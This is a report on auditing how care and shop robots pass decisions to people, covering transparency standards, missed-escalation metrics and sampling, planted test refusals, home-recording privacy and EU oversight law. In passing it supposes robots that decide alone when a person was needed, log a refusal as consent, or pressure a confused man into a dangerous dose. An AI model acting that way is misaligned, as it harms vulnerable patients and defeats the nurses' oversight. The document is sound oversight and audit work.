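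IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of several groups, including users, accident investigators and expert witnesses. At level 3 for users, the robot can explain its most recent action on request. At level 4, it can also explain what it would do in a hypothetical situation, so a user could ask a care robot what it would do if she refused tomorrow's tablet. The standard does not set the level that a care robot must reach, and a robot that can explain its rules may still be following bad ones.

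### A checklist for escalations

Haryanto's 2026 workshop paper on software agents, *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, proposes four rules that an agent must never break. These rules can serve as a checklist for a robot's records.

| Haryanto's rule | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| No orphan action | Did a rule that a responsible person had approved, and that was still in force, permit this action? |
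| No stale execution | Were the facts behind the action still current, or had the prescriber changed the dose that afternoon? |
| Mandatory escalation | If the action was outside the rule, did the robot stop and send its full reasons to the person the rule names? |
| No silent override | Does the record show that the action went through the separate check? |

Haryanto proposes the system but has not yet built or tested it. In the paper's text, the software records each decision before acting on it, but in the algorithm it records the decision last. If a robot recorded last and its battery failed just after it released a tablet, a carer might find no record of the dose and give another. The robot should record what it is about to do, and afterwards add whether it succeeded.

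Haryanto also suggests measuring how long an outside reviewer takes to reconstruct a decision. A provider can run a simple version of this test by giving ten records to a nurse from another service. If she cannot work out who made each decision and why, the records are inadequate, however much data they contain.

### The cost of recording someone at home

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open what a black box must record, over what period, and how to keep the data private. These questions are harder in a home than in a cockpit, because a pilot leaves the recorder behind after a flight, while a home robot could record someone's phone calls, visitors and family arguments all day. It would also record visiting care workers, who may have had no say in this.

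A permanent recording of everything would invade most people's privacy too much. A robot could instead overwrite sound and pictures after 24 hours and save only the 30 seconds around each offer of a dose. With four doses a day, it would keep two minutes of sound out of each day's 1,440. The written record could be kept longer because it reveals much less.

However, the robot can save clips only of events it has recognised. The recording of a fall like Rose's would be lost unless somebody found her and saved it within a day. People should be able to choose how long their recordings are kept, because a healthy woman who values her privacy may accept that risk, while someone who has already fallen twice may want them kept longer.

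The provider also has to limit who uses the records. Winfield and colleagues point out that information from major aviation accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. A provider could similarly keep its audit records out of staff discipline and away from the officials who set a person's support hours. If Mrs Evans thinks a refusal could reduce her care, she might release the tablet and throw it away.

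### Four audit measures

An auditor can sort every decision into one of four groups:

| | Robot passed it to a person | Robot decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a person | A | B |
| Did not need a person | C | D |

The main measures are then:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Missed-escalation rate | B ÷ (A + B) |
| Needless-escalation rate | C ÷ (C + D) |
| Time to answer | Time of the person's decision − time of the robot's first call |
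| Share of outcomes changed | Cases in which the person departed from the robot's proposal ÷ all cases the person decided |

Average answer times can leave out unanswered calls. If a nurse answers nine calls in four minutes each and never answers the tenth, the average for answered calls is four minutes. The provider should also report the share of all calls that got a decision before the deadline, which is at most 90% in this example.

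A low share of changed outcomes does not measure how carefully people checked, and neither does the agreement rate in Utah's prescription pilot. The provider should also count how many people who refused a dose took it after the call. If almost all of them did, an auditor should ask some of them whether the nurse helped them or pressed them until they gave in.

### Why escalated cases cannot reveal missed ones

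Suppose two robots each make 10,000 decisions in a year:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to a person | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, needed a person | 180 | 180 |
| Decided alone | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Of these, needed a person | 20 | 180 |
| Missed-escalation rate | 10% | 50% |

An auditor who reads only the escalated cases sees 180 from each robot that needed a person and 20 that didn't. The auditor can't tell from those 400 files that Robot 2 misses half the decisions that need a person.

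An auditor can detect the difference by randomly sampling the decisions that each robot made alone. In a sample of 300 from each robot, the auditor would expect to find about 0.6 misses by Robot 1 and 5.5 by Robot 2. The chance of finding none is about 54% for Robot 1 and 0.4% for Robot 2.

If the auditor finds no misses in the sample, there may still be some among the other decisions. When a share *p* of the decisions are misses, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

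p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 decisions, the bound is 0.99%, or about 1%. Applied to 9,800 decisions, 1% is 98 missed escalations. Added to the 180 necessary calls, these would put the missed-escalation rate at 35%. To show that this rate is below 5%, the auditor would need a sample of roughly 3,000 decisions with no misses.

Few providers can afford that, so they should look hardest where misses are most likely. An auditor might read every case in which someone answered an offer of medicine with anything other than a clear yes, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because the software may have recorded a refusal as a yes.

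The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only 80%, the upper bound rises from about 1% to about 1.2%. Two people should judge each case separately, without knowing whether the robot escalated it. Some reviewers should be people who receive care. The sample should cover many households, because 300 decisions from one home are weak evidence about any other.

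A sample of recorded decisions would not include Rose's fall, because the robot never registered it. To find such events, the auditor needs other evidence, such as pill counts, care workers' notes and conversations with the person. One method is to pick random hours from the past week and compare the robot's log with these sources.

### Planted cases and changes to the rules

Planted cases can test the robot as well as the nurse. A tester plays a patient and refuses dummy tablets in different ways, such as mumbling, turning away or asking the robot to leave the tablet by the kettle. The testers agree on the right response beforehand, so they can calculate the missed-escalation rate directly. If the robot fails to pass on 5 of 50 staged refusals, the rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Real patients may speak less clearly than the testers, so a good result doesn't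 replace the sample of real decisions.

The provider should repeat the tests whenever a rule, the model or its instructions change. It can also run last month's recorded situations through the old and new versions and ask a nurse to review each case where the two versions differ. This comparison would have exposed the loss of the two-hour wait when researchers turned their rule for refused medicine into code. Checks of the old version are weak evidence about the new one, so the count of 300 decisions starts again.

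### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal duties on logs and human oversight, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason was that technical standards were taking longer to write than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared.

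Some of the Act's other rules already apply. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans AI that exploits someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A robot that kept pressuring a confused man until he took a dangerous extra dose might break that ban.

The main duties for high-risk systems are:

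| Article | Duty | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | Manufacturer |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, monitor, overrule and stop it | Manufacturer |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Manufacturer |
| 26 | Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months; report serious incidents | Care company or shop |

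The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the care company or shop the "deployer". Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Many care and retail robots will fall outside some or all of these duties:

| Robot or software | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Shop robot that checks faces against a watchlist | High-risk under Annex III, from 2 December 2027 |
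| Care robot that infers emotions from a face or voice | Usually high-risk under Annex III, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software a public authority uses to cut or grant someone's support | Usually high-risk under Annex III, from 2 December 2027 |
| Robot that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | High-risk under Annex I, from 2 August 2028 |
| Other robot whose AI performs a safety function and needs outside assessment | Machinery law instead, with new AI rules due by 2 August 2028 |
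| Robot that only scans shelves or guides customers | Usually not high-risk |

Under the change for machinery, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on design, logs, monitoring and incident reports. It does not have to reflect Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people. Unless a robot also falls under Annex III, or another law imposes this duty, its manufacturer would have to make oversight possible, but the care company would not have to appoint someone competent to do it.

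The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A daughter who buys a robot for her mother therefore has none of a deployer's duties under the Act, such as keeping logs. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

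### Enabling oversight and routing a decision

A duty to enable oversight requires that a person be able to step in, while a duty to route a decision requires the machine to leave that particular decision to a person. The oversight duty in the European Commission's *Article 14* page is almost entirely an enabling one. The person in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely, but nothing in the article requires a robot to call a nurse when someone refuses a dose. A robot could therefore have an excellent override button and still not alert the nurse when she might need to use it.

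The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a shopper's face to a watchlist. Before a shop acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. Article 12 also requires these systems' logs to identify who checked the results. If this EU rule had applied to Rite Aid's shops, an employee who received a phone alert could not lawfully have decided alone to confront a customer.

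Machinery law also provides for human supervision without referring the robot's decisions to the supervisor. The EU's new Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Under the text on EUR-Lex, the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must get alerts about dangerous situations, but the supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. These controls can be used to prevent a collision, but not to decide what the robot should do when someone refuses a medication tablet.

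The same regulation requires some machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. It also requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions to be kept for five years. Both records are kept exclusively to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies. A care provider therefore needs its own decision records for an audit, and cannot assume that a family will be able to see the manufacturer's records.

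### Data protection and solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to companies that store a robot's recordings, even if the family's own use of the robot is exempt as a household activity. Health data get extra protection, and a company normally has to assess the risks before it monitors vulnerable people in their homes.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Software that cut a man's support hours would have such an effect, and a robot that locked away an essential medicine might, but a medicine reminder does not. Decisions with these effects are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented, and the conditions are stricter for health data. When the basis is a contract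 or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to an automated decision if a person approves it only as a formality. European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. Australia's aged-care assessors did not. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a robot's recommendation might count as the decision if nurses almost always follow it.

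The GDPR comes closer than Article 14 of the AI Act to requiring robots to pass decisions to a person, because it can forbid a machine to decide alone. But it does not specify which person should decide, or set a deadline short enough for decisions about medicines. A human review a week later would not help someone who needs levodopa within half an hour. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

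### Medical devices and service robots

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a robot if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treating a disease. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs assessment by an outside body, while a simple reminder may not count as a medical device. Two nearly identical robots can therefore face different rules if their manufacturers state different intended purposes. Makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 14971, a standard for identifying hazards, reducing the risks and monitoring them after sale. The hazards they identify should include missed escalations.

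ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for personal care robots that are not medical devices. Winfield and colleagues explain that its 2014 edition covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. The hazards it covers include incorrect autonomous decisions, but it deals with safety rather than ethics. For example, a robot could hand someone a tablet safely but ignore their refusal to take it. The British guide BS 8611 covers more of the ethical issues. Its 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception and loss of privacy, with ways to reduce each one and check that the measures work.

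Compliance with these standards does not show that a nurse will respond well when the robot calls. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests of the AI Act's oversight duty, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For example, a checklist can confirm that the nurse's console has an override button, and an experiment with planted errors can show whether she uses it.
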